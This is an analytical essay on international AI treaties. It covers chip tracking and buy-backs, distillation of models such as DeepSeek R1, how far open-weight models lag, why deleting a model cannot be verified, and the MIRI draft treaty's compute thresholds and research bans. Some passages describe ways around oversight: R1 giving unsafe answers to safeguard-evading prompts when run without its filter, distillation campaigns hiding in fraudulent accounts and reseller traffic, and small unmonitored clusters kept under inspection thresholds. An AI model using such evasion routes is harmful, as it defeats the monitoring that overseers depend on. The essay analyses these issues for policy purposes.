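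The cheapest remedy is for each party to declare its chips when it joins the treaty, and for the others to compare the declaration with what manufacturers delivered. Public data are too rough for this comparison. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 3 million chips of its Blackwell generation outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI had estimated 2.54 million from revenue and prices. An error of 460,000 chips is far too large for checking declarations under a treaty, even though Nvidia is the supplier Epoch AI knows most about. Inspectors would need the manufacturers' delivery records, preferably with a serial number for every chip, and would then have to track resales.

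Owners could also move their chips into a limited number of monitored data centers, known as consolidation. Inspectors could then watch the chips continuously and, as a last resort, confirm that the power was off. Most of the world's computing power is already in large sites, so consolidation would mainly affect smaller owners. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, and only one, a draft treaty, requires consolidation. It would apply to clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents.

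Consolidation does little against a government that decides to leave the treaty. The chips would still be on its territory, already gathered in a few places, and it could expel the inspectors and restart the chips within days. The other parties would gain warning, though, because they would know when the inspectors left and how much computing power the government had. They would not know this about chips at hidden sites.

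Military data centers would probably cause the most trouble. *The Closing Window* points out that governments may refuse to include them in any tracking system. It adds that a country that honestly tracks all its chips still has to prove this to its rivals. Satellite images and delivery records could help it do so without an inspector entering the building, but they work best for large sites.

That paper also recommends that, before any treaty, governments discourage direct sales to small buyers, who would rent from large cloud companies instead, and require new chips to report their location. Starting early would help greatly because the stock grows so quickly. If capacity keeps growing 2.6-fold a year and manufacturers begin tracking every new chip now, today's untracked chips will make up 38% of the stock in one year and 15% in two. The number of untracked chips will stay the same, however,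 and a hidden cluster's usefulness depends on its size, not its share of the world total.

### Buying back or destroying chips

Destroying chips is the only remedy that reduces how many a government could restart. It is also easy to verify, since an inspector can check a chip's serial number and watch a machine crush it.

Buying the chips first would be expensive. Huang put Nvidia's revenue from 4 million chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, at $100 billion. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, the 3 million Blackwell chips would add about $110 billion. Buying back only the chips of these two generations that Nvidia sold outside China by October 2025 would therefore cost governments around $210 billion at the original prices. The Star puts the industry's 2025 spending on specialized chips and data centers at about $400 billion. Used chips might ordinarily be cheaper, but a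 freeze would make them scarce and raise their price.

Destroying a large part of the installed chips would end many uses that have nothing to do with frontier models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Google and Meta use much of their computing power to choose advertisements and recommend content, and that cloud companies rent chips to all kinds of customers.

A smaller program looks more practical. Buying a million chips from small owners at $25,000 each would cost $25 billion, about an eighth as much as the larger program. It would focus on the chips that inspectors are least likely to find and give their owners a reason to come forward. Large companies could keep their chips at monitored sites. But a buy-back would not recover chips that a government had hidden on purpose, because that government would not want to sell.

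### Buying chips before the freeze

*The Closing Window* warns that countries expecting a freeze might stockpile chips beforehand to keep some unmonitored capacity after restrictions take effect. Companies would also have a commercial reason to stockpile, since chips bought before the freeze would last for years and gain value once nobody could buy new ones.

Stockpiling before a freeze would probably change who has the chips more than how many exist. Leading AI companies already want more chips than they can get, and manufacturers could not quickly make many more. Epoch AI thinks the supply of high-bandwidth memory was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025. If governments outbid cloud companies, chips that would have gone to large, visible data centers might go to warehouses or military sites instead.

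Negotiators could weaken this incentive by basing each party's limit on its holdings before the talks became public. Parties would have to put any chips bought later into monitored storage or return them to the seller. SALT II's definition of a new missile relied on a similar cutoff. A cutoff for AI chips would work only if good delivery records already existed for that date, which is another reason to start tracking early.

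### Freezing unequal holdings

An early cutoff date would also preserve the American lead. The United States has about seven times as much AI computing power within its borders as China. The five largest American companies own about 13 times as much as all Chinese companies combined, not counting smuggled chips. Under a freeze at those levels, China would have to accept a large disadvantage for as long as the treaty lasted. If chips wore out at the same rate on both sides, the ratio would not change.

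Equal limits would be hard for the United States to accept. To match China, it would have to destroy or switch off about 86% of its computing power. If China instead built up to the American level, the world's stock would grow by 62%, which is less than the industry now adds in a year. But China would be building for years while American companies could not expand, and inspectors would have to monitor a large construction program during a freeze.

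SALT I let the Soviet Union keep more launchers than the United States, but the United States was ahead in multiple-warhead missiles and had more long-range bombers, which the agreement did not limit. An AI treaty has no such obvious trade, because the United States leads in both chips and models.

A compromise could set different limits for different uses. China might build more capacity for running existing models, in monitored sites, while both countries accepted the same limit on chips used for training and research. American companies would keep most of their chips but could no longer use their whole advantage to develop new models. Inspectors would have to check how chips were used as well as how many there were. A freeze on chip production alone would not give them the right to check use.

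## Trained models that no input limit can recall

Models that have already been trained would remain even if a treaty stopped the production of new chips and inspectors watched old ones being destroyed. DeepSeek, for example, published the weights of its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, so anyone could download them. It also published six smaller models that it had trained using R1.

### How R1 taught smaller models to reason

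DeepSeek built R1 on the pretrained version of V3. It first trained a test model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with rewards for correct answers in the right format and no human examples of reasoning. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 16% to 78%. DeepSeek then trained R1, adding examples that made its reasoning easier to read. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), all of this took 147,000 hours on H800 chips, about 5% of what V3 needed.

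The smaller models learned by distillation, in which a weaker "student" model trains on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The technique goes back at least to a 2015 paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, cited in Toner's US Senate testimony (2026). DeepSeek began with questions whose answers it could check, mostly in mathematics and programming. An intermediate version of R1 wrote several answers to each, including its full reasoning, and DeepSeek kept only the correct, readable ones. That produced about 600,000 examples, and DeepSeek added 200,000 more on general subjects such as writing and translation.

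The students were open-weight models that Alibaba and Meta had already pretrained. Each student learned to predict R1's text one token at a time, as in pretraining. That text showed how R1 broke up a problem and checked its work, as well as the final answer. DeepSeek trained the students on each example two or three times, without reinforcement learning.

This took very little compute. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion in total. For a student with 32 billion weights, the usual approximation of six operations per weight per token gives

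6 × (32 × 10^9) × (4.3 × 10^9) × (2 to 3 passes) ≈ 1.7 to 2.5 × 10^21 FLOP

At the speed and rental price assumed earlier, that is 1,100 to 1,700 hours on an H100, which would cost about $3,000. Creating the examples took another 5,000 H800-hours.

DeepSeek also trained the same 32-billion-weight model by reinforcement learning alone, without a teacher. It didn't publish how many chip-hours this took, but R1-Zero, which uses about as many weights per token, took 101,000 for a run of similar length.

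| Model | Chip-hours after pretraining | AIME 2024 | PhD-level science | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 (the teacher) | 147,000 | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | about 1,100 to 1,700 | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, reinforcement learning alone | perhaps 100,000 | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

The distilled model did much better than the one trained without a teacher, using perhaps a sixtieth of the chip time. It also came close to OpenAI's o1, which had solved 74% of the same mathematics problems when OpenAI announced it four months earlier.

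The student still needs a good pretrained model to start from. If Alibaba trained this one on as much text as its 72-billion-weight version, pretraining took nearly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, around 2,000 times as much as the distillation. A compute cap could stop someone from pretraining a new student, but not from using one of the many already public.

Distillation also copies some abilities better than others. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 29% on the mathematics competition, while OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9%. On the science questions it scored 34% to GPT-4o's 50%, and it did about half as well as GPT-4o at programming. A small model can learn a way of working through mathematics problems, but it can store less knowledge than a large one.

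### A file that outlasts the chips

The weights of a leading open model take up about a terabyte, according to *The Closing Window*. The largest open model is now Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scaling01 puts at 2.8 trillion weights. If each weight is compressed to half a byte, as is common, the file is 1.4 terabytes. It would fit on an ordinary portable drive and take about three hours to download at one gigabit per second. Chips fail and models go out of date, but a copy of the weights will work as well in ten years as it does now.

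Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window* estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them could hold the compressed Kimi K3. Six of Nvidia's newer GB300s, with 288 gigabytes each, could hold it with some memory left over. By arithmetic speed, those six count as 15 H100s, just below the 16 at which one draft treaty would require owners to move their chips to a monitored site.

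A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer ban a user, add a filter or withdraw the model. DeepSeek tested R1 with prompts designed to get around its safeguards, and the model alone gave unsafe answers 86% of the time. With the filter that DeepSeek runs on its own service, the figure was 4%, mostly because the service refused to answer. Someone who downloads R1 can run it without the filter.

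### Why a government can't prove that it deleted a model

Barnett argued in August 2026 that if two governments agreed a model was too dangerous to exist, neither could prove to the other that it had deleted every copy. Ordinary training creates many copies, because developers spread the model over thousands of chips and regularly save its weights in case of a failure. Even with tamper-proof logs of where the copies went, somebody might reconstruct the weights from physical signals from the chips, such as their power use. This would be much easier for the developer than for an outside thief, and the developer may have the most reason to keep a copy. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

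Satellites can confirm that a country has demolished a radar, and inspectors can count the missiles it destroys. These checks work because the object is large or hard to replace. To verify that a country has deleted a trained model, inspectors would have to show that no copy of the file exists on any drive in the country, including in military buildings they can't enter.

The difficulty grows as more people get the weights. If only the developer has them, Barnett would at least want inspectors to monitor what the developer's chips run and watch for attempts to move the weights, though someone might have taken a copy before the monitoring began. If the developer has shared the weights with a small group, the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further. Barnett considers a public release almost impossible to reverse.

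Barnett concludes that a treaty should prevent the training of dangerous models instead of trying to contain them afterwards. But he points out that nobody knows what a model will be able to do until someone trains it. Governments would therefore have to stop early and give up some harmless models, or risk stopping only after someone has trained a dangerous one.

A secret copy of a model is of limited use without secret chips, which is the best reason to think governments could tolerate some uncertainty about deletion. If inspectors controlled all the large data centers, a government that had kept a forbidden model could run it only at hidden sites. But a hidden site with 1,000 chips could run thousands of copies of a finished model at once, even though it would need at least several years to complete a 10^26-FLOP training run. Inspectors who looked only for sites big enough to train a frontier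 model would miss such a site.

### How far open models trail the best ones

A company can keep a capability to itself only until downloadable models catch up. Epoch AI found that the best downloadable, or open-weight, models had trailed the best private ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on its capabilities index. They scored eight points lower, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists longer lags on more specialized tests.

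| Test | Published | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | October 2025 | about 3 months |
| Epoch AI's capabilities index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly from photos | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Epoch AI's index of hacking ability | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The top open model for hacking was GLM 5.3, which broke into six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. It trailed the best private model by 6 to 7 months, so once the best private model reaches a given level, defenders have roughly that long to prepare before an open model matches it.

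These estimates of the lag may be too low, because developers can prepare for public tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on those with private questions. It also finds that the gap was smallest when R1 came out. CAISI found a similar difference between public and private tests when it evaluated DeepSeek V4. For capabilities that matter in practice, 6 to 10 months is probably a better guide than 4.

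Developers of open-weight models have also needed much less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, about an eleventh of its rough estimate of 6.6 × 10^25 for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on the index, two points below GPT-5, which had come out less than six months earlier. Even a ban on training runs above 10^25 FLOP would have allowed Kimi K2.5's training run.

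Capabilities take somewhat longer to reach hardware that an individual can own. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models that matched the best from 6 to 12 months before. Epoch AI thought the real lag might be longer, because small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks. The 32-billion-weight model distilled from R1, for example, takes up 16 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, which is half the memory of such a card.

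### The dispute over distilling American models

DeepSeek distilled its own model, but a developer can also distill a competitor's by sending it questions through its public interface and training on the answers. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers' use of their models' answers to train competing systems. Suspicions that Chinese companies trained on such answers anyway date back to 2024, when, according to Just Security, Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's interface.

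American companies made more detailed accusations in February 2026. OpenAI sent a memo to a congressional committee, and Google described attempts to extract capabilities from its Gemini models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

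The US government took up the complaint. In April the White House said it would share intelligence with American companies and help develop defenses, according to New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026). American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. CyberScoop reported that on September 8 the National Security Agency and two other agencies named six Chinese companies and wrote that distillation formed "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The agencies estimated the scale at billions of tokens since late 2024, according to MeriTalk.

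China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the next day. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that the ministry called distillation a neutral technique used by developers everywhere, including Americans, and accused Washington of a double standard. It threatened countermeasures if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. Chen and Li, who write for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, also note that the American advisory offered no evidence.

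The practice is well documented. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) presents the results of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records. In one case, university researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from o1 and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to train an Alibaba model. People dispute how much the practice has narrowed the gap between Chinese and American models. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, along with engineering, algorithms and data.

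Anthropic's figures suggest that the role of distillation differs by company. The 150,000 exchanges it attributed to DeepSeek are less than a fifth of the number of examples DeepSeek used to distill R1, while the 13 million it attributed to MiniMax are 16 times that number. R1-Zero is evidence against the official's view, since it learned to reason without a teacher's worked examples. But DeepSeek's own comparison shows how much compute a teacher can save. Distillation probably does more to explain how cheaply Chinese companies caught up than whether they could have caught up without it.

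A treaty on chips would not address distillation. Negotiators could add a duty to police it, but the other side would have trouble checking compliance, because a single question sent to train a rival model looks like an ordinary customer's question. Anthropic detects distillation campaigns from patterns across many accounts, and resellers hide this traffic by mixing it with ordinary requests.

### China's draft controls on exporting models

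China has begun to restrict the movement of models too. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of AI agents that serve national defense or critical information infrastructure, as well as the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. Other technologies would need a license. Companies have had to register some transfers in advance since the day of the announcement, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

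The draft covers installing a restricted model abroad, but not giving foreigners access to it over the internet. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports.

The controls exempt public technology, and a government can't take back weights that people around the world have downloaded. R1 and Kimi K3 would stay available whatever Beijing decided. The controls could still matter for future models, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open weights. If Beijing refused licenses for the strongest future models, the open-weight lag would probably grow. The controls also exempt online access, so a foreign developer could still distill a Chinese model that it wasn't allowed to download.

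### What followers lose when the leaders stop

Copying has limits that help a treaty. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill and worse algorithms and models to steal. Every model distilled from R1 scored below R1 on every test that DeepSeek reported for both. The Shanghai researchers who trained a model on o1's answers warned that heavy reliance on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

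A student model isn't strictly limited to its teacher's level, however. DeepSeek expected reinforcement learning after distillation to improve its students substantially, and a developer could combine several teachers with different strengths. But DeepSeek concluded that further progress may require stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. Both take a lot of compute, which a treaty can limit.

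The slowdown would also come late. A freeze on new frontier models would leave the existing ones in service, so followers could keep training on their outputs until they caught up. If a treaty stopped frontier training at the end of 2026 but still allowed smaller training runs and open releases, the lags measured this year imply that somebody would publish weights as good as those of the best models on sale at the freeze. This would happen between about May and October 2027. A version that runs on a gaming card might follow by the end of that year or somewhat later. Companies could delay this by keeping their best models off the market, since followers need to query a model to distill it.

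Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation requires advanced chips and so strengthens the case for export controls. This is only partly convincing. If MiniMax's 13 million exchanges were as long as R1's examples, training a model the size of V3 on all of them once would take about 11,000 H100-hours, which a hundred H100s could complete in under five days. Chips matter much more for pretraining the student model, for any later reinforcement learning, and for serving the finished model to customers.

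Heavy use of a copied model still needs hardware. Six GB300s could hold Kimi K3. At the rate in Nvidia's test of coding agents, they would run about 350 agents at once, and probably fewer with so large a model. That is plenty for a criminal group looking for software flaws, but a government that wanted tens of thousands of agents would need hundreds of chips or more. Barnett accepts that dangerous uses that need a lot of inference might be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor.

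## A draft treaty that limits chips and also bans research

Because governments can't recall a trained model, a treaty would have to stop developers from training dangerous ones. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains such a treaty, drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The draft's fifteen articles would limit chips and training runs, and ban research that lets developers do more with the same chips. The goal is to prevent artificial superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for it.

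### Limits on training and chips

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval in advance and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Only at a declared, monitored site |
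| Running models that existed before the treaty | Allowed |

The draft treaty's ban on new models starts at 10^24 FLOP, which is less than the training compute of DeepSeek-V3. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that the institute wanted a wide safety margin because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. The paper still calls the threshold a gamble that this much compute won't be enough to create one with the methods and data available when the treaty begins.

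DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours to turn V3 into its reasoning model R1. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, that is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, twice the treaty's limit on further training. The true figure may be lower, because reinforcement learning often leaves chips partly idle. But distilling R1 into a reasoning model with 32 billion weights took only about a hundredth as much compute, too little to have needed approval.

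Under the draft treaty, a cluster would need monitoring if either its arithmetic speed or its memory exceeds that of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The memory limit covers some clusters that could run copied models but fall under the speed limit. For example, the six GB300s that could hold Kimi K3 would stay under the speed limit, but their 1,728 gigabytes of memory exceed the limit of 1,280 gigabytes. A smaller model such as R1 would still fit on an unmonitored cluster.

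Governments would have 120 days to find the larger clusters, register them and move them to monitored sites. Inspectors would follow every new chip from the factory to its data center, and a factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. MIRI admits that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find a cluster of 16 H100s, which is far smaller than anything satellites can detect.

A technical body would run the system and could revise its thresholds. It would test models trained in the monitored range and could lower the thresholds if a given amount of compute began to produce more capable models. Its director could make an urgent change immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. This is much faster than the move from limits on missile launchers to limits on warheads, which took years. But either country could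 veto a lower threshold that hurt its own companies.

### Why the draft also restricts research

Sixteen H100s running continuously at half their peak 8-bit speed would perform 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in 730 days. Scher and colleagues consider a two-year run somewhat impractical, so they would leave clusters of that size unmonitored. But the time needed to reach a given capability falls as algorithms improve. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, a run started on the same chips one year from now could match a model trained today with 10^24 FLOP in 122 days, and a run started two years from now could do so in 20 days.

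| Yearly rise in efficiency | Days needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-fold | 122 | 20 | 0.1 |
| 3-fold | 243 | 81 | 3 |
| 1.5-fold | 487 | 324 | 96 |

To restore the original two years, governments would have to shrink the permitted cluster by the same factor. At the sixfold rate, the limit would fall from 16 H100s to 2.7 after one year and to less than half of one after two. Inspectors would soon have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and think it would be wrong to try, so they would ban the research instead.

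They base this argument on a threefold yearly rise, which is near the bottom of the range of estimates, so their case is stronger if the higher estimates are right. They also worry about sudden jumps. By one estimate they cite, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, which equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. Another invention with that large an effect could make the thresholds obsolete before the technical body noticed. Researchers might also find an alternative to today's neural networks that needs far fewer chips.

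The 10^24 FLOP threshold probably already allows more capable models than it did when the draft appeared in November 2025. If efficiency has risen sixfold since then, a training run of 10^24 FLOP now produces a model about as capable as one that took 6 × 10^24 FLOP at the time. That is more compute than DeepSeek-R1 or OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took, and MIRI had set the threshold a little below what models like those used. MIRI expected some of this change, since it imagined the treaty taking effect one to two years after the draft.

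A research ban could help without stopping all progress. The bottom row of the table uses an illustrative rate of 1.5-fold a year for efficiency gains from secret and accidental discoveries that continue under a ban. At that rate, a hidden cluster would take more than four years to become as useful as it would in one year at the sixfold rate. Koopmanschap and Barten list the effect of research bans among the questions that still need study.

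### How other drafts handle better algorithms

Three other proposals set numerical limits: *A Narrow Path* (Andrea Miotti and colleagues, 2025), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025). The table uses Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. An H100's peak speed is about 10^15 FLOP per second, so the speed limit in *A Narrow Path* equals the combined peak speed of about 10,000 H100s, and the limit in *Keep the Future Human* equals that of about 100,000.

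| Draft | Bans training above | Licenses or monitors training above | Bans computing speed above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No ban |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | Not specified | Not specified |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

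A ban at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, because they used less than a tenth of that compute. A ban at 10^25 FLOP would have ruled out GPT-5, by Epoch AI's rough estimate. The MIRI draft would also have banned Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

Aguirre would cap the compute that goes into a model and limit how fast an AI system can run, so the limits cover inference as well as training. But Aguirre concedes in a footnote to *Keep the Future Human* that a compute limit would not stay useful for long if the most capable AI systems improved as fast as image recognition, where the compute needed had fallen 2.5-fold a year. Most estimates for language models are higher. Aguirre's fallback is to lower the limit over time or, if compute stops mattering much, to regulate by risk or capability.

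Al Ramiah and colleagues also expect any fixed threshold to become outdated soon. They would have an expert panel revise it regularly, using a broad set of capability tests. If a model reached a given score with less compute than any earlier model had needed, the panel could lower the threshold. These revisions would keep the threshold current but wouldn't stop it from falling.

*A Narrow Path* aims to prevent superintelligence for 20 years. If efficiency rose only threefold a year over that period, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about 3.5 billion-fold. A single H100 could then match today's 10^27-FLOP run in 12 minutes. Progress would surely slow long before that, but no fixed cap could last 20 years if progress continued at anything near recent rates. The plan would also ban AI systems that improve other AI systems, which would block automated research but still allow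 human researchers to find better methods.

### What governments could undo later

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett, who helped write the MIRI draft, lists 15 developments that could make such a treaty unworkable and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| Barnett's rating | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible to reverse | Better algorithms; new approaches to AI and inference-time scaling; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can spread and survive without human help |
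| Difficult to reverse | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training spread across many small sites; failed research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; governments' refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

Governments can repair a monitoring system or change their minds about inspections, but they can't make researchers forget a published method. Chips are an intermediate case because inspectors could still find and collect them, though at great expense. Training across many small sites also depends on knowledge that is hard to take back, yet Barnett rates it as only difficult to reverse. This is probably because governments could respond in several ways, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for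 the traffic it produces.

The ratings are one researcher's judgment, but they support acting on research early. A two-year delay in monitoring chips would leave inspectors with more chips to find, while the algorithms discovered in those two years would be permanently available to everyone. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some research restrictions to restrain AI for more than a few months.

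### Defining the banned research

The draft would restrict four kinds of research:

- training methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- methods for training outside monitored sites or evading the compute thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs

The last two would limit the gains from replacing old chips with better ones. The technical body would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work they must prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

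It would be hard to draw the line between banned and permitted research. A regulator could call a faster calculation such as FlashAttention either ordinary engineering or a more efficient way to train. A method that makes models follow instructions more reliably might count as safety research or as an improvement in capability. The draft is also unclear about inference, because the article on restricted research covers training methods but the commentary extends the ban to inference algorithms. The definition of frontier methods leaves out prompting, although the technical body would have to watch for new prompts that make old models much more capable.

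Governments have had to define restricted research before. The American Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even if that person was a private citizen, and officials still decide what the rule covers. But nuclear weapons research began inside government programs, while thousands of people in private companies and universities already know how to train language models. Scher and colleagues accept that this makes AI research harder to restrict. A regulator could probably ban the obvious cases, such as a project to train the same model with a tenth of the compute. Less obvious cases would cause frequent disputes, which the regulator would have to settle without publishing the details of the dangerous methods.

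### Checking what researchers do

The draft's best tool for enforcing the ban is a list of permitted methods. Training runs above 10^22 FLOP could use only those methods, and American and Chinese inspectors would read the code for each run on site before approving it. A new method in the code would be evidence that somebody had done banned research. A company that made a discovery in secret couldn't use it in a large legal run.

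The list doesn't apply to smaller runs, which would have been enough to develop about half of the improvements in Barnett's catalog. Governments would have to discourage such work through the law and by keeping track of people. American and Chinese officials could interview each other's researchers, with a representative of the researchers' own government present. They could also track where former AI researchers work and place auditors in risky organizations. Whistleblowers and their families could get asylum.

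Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers. They counted 2,708 listed contributors across six models, then allowed for companies that publish no list. Only hundreds of people may be critical to frontier development. David Luan, who headed Amazon's AI research lab, said there were fewer than 150 people he would trust with a huge compute budget. Officials could plausibly keep in touch with a group that small. But tens of thousands more people attend the main AI conferences, and millions know the basics.

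Secret government programs are a harder problem. Barnett points out that a government that keeps inspectors out of its military data centers may keep them out of classified research too. An honest government would also struggle to prove it had no such program. Barnett does see an advantage in that other countries might notice if a government recruited many top researchers and they stopped appearing in public.

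The draft allows up to 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, and a government would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours. But the treaty's executive council must approve each inspection by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own laboratories. A veto would look suspicious, and the other country could still rely on its spies. But inspections that either country can refuse would not give them much confidence that the other is complying.

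### Cost, secrecy and freedom of inquiry

Scher and colleagues raise several objections to their own plan. It would mean giving up useful AI, costing companies and investors a lot of money, and surrendering the American lead. They reply that people could keep using existing models and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify these losses. The reply is persuasive only to someone who accepts a risk of roughly that size. A person who puts the risk at one in a thousand would probably think a ban lasting decades gives up far too much.

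Inspectors who read training code and data could also leak trade secrets or private information. The draft would require their access to be logged and forbid them to remove data or storage devices. It would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, including military ones. These lighter checks would protect secrets but make violations harder to detect at the sites where a government would be most likely to hide them.

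Limits on what scientists may study and publish would meet strong resistance, and in the United States they might be unconstitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether blocking publication violated freedom of speech. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea" but defend this one as narrow. They point out that biologists voluntarily gave up some dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA in 1975. The draft treaty, however, would let governments punish researchers who disagreed with its rules.

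A government that can track researchers and computers could also use that power against its critics. Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps in the hands of one to ten people. But that comparison doesn't make the new powers safe, and the draft offers few specific protections beyond giving different countries a role in inspections and keeping the ban narrow. Scher and colleagues suggest that each country could add its own safeguards.

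### Once AI does the research

Interviews and employment records can't reveal what an AI system is working on. The draft aims to halt progress before AI can automate AI research, so it would leave existing models available for ordinary use. Inspectors would check that monitored chips were running models and not training them, but a company could ask those models to look for better algorithms. METR estimates that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, which suggests that this problem partly exists today.

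*The Closing Window* proposes two ways to handle models that can do dangerous work. Inspectors could check users' questions for banned tasks, or permit only models too weak to do such work. The first would mean reading or automatically scanning an enormous amount of private activity. The second would take the best current models out of service, so the treaty would require giving up far more than the draft suggests.

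Neither response would stop work at a small hidden site. Under the draft's memory limit, someone could keep four GB300s without monitoring. At the rate in Nvidia's test, those chips could run about 230 coding agents at once, though such a small group would probably run fewer. The owner would need other chips to test the agents' ideas, but a few more unmonitored machines might be enough for small experiments. The list of permitted methods would keep any discovery out of large legal runs, but it wouldn't stop the owner from using it in a hidden run.

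The research ban would therefore have been easier to enforce in November 2025 than it would be now. If negotiators wait until AI can find important new algorithms by itself, they will have to control the use of existing models as well as the training of new ones.

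## Limits tied to what models can do

A limit on chips or training compute restrains AI less as algorithms improve, so the MIRI draft would also restrict research. In the autumn of 2026, leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic suggested ways to limit the models themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist would use pretraining loss as the starting point for a limit. Anthropic's leaders prefer tests of finished models, waiting periods, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies.

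### OpenAI's proposal to limit pretraining loss

During pretraining, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss is high when it gave low probabilities to the tokens that actually followed. Over a text of N tokens,

L = −(1/N) × (log p1 + log p2 + … + log pN)

where p1 is the probability the model gave to the first token, p2 to the second, and so on. Perplexity is e^L. A loss of 0.9 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, so the model is about as uncertain as someone guessing among two and a half equally likely tokens. Developers measure loss on held-out text, which the model never saw in training.

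In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that the intelligence of modern AI comes mostly from learning to predict a very large body of data, and that other methods mainly harness that intelligence. OpenAI published the losses of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code, with the post. Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would promise not to cross each limit until they reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

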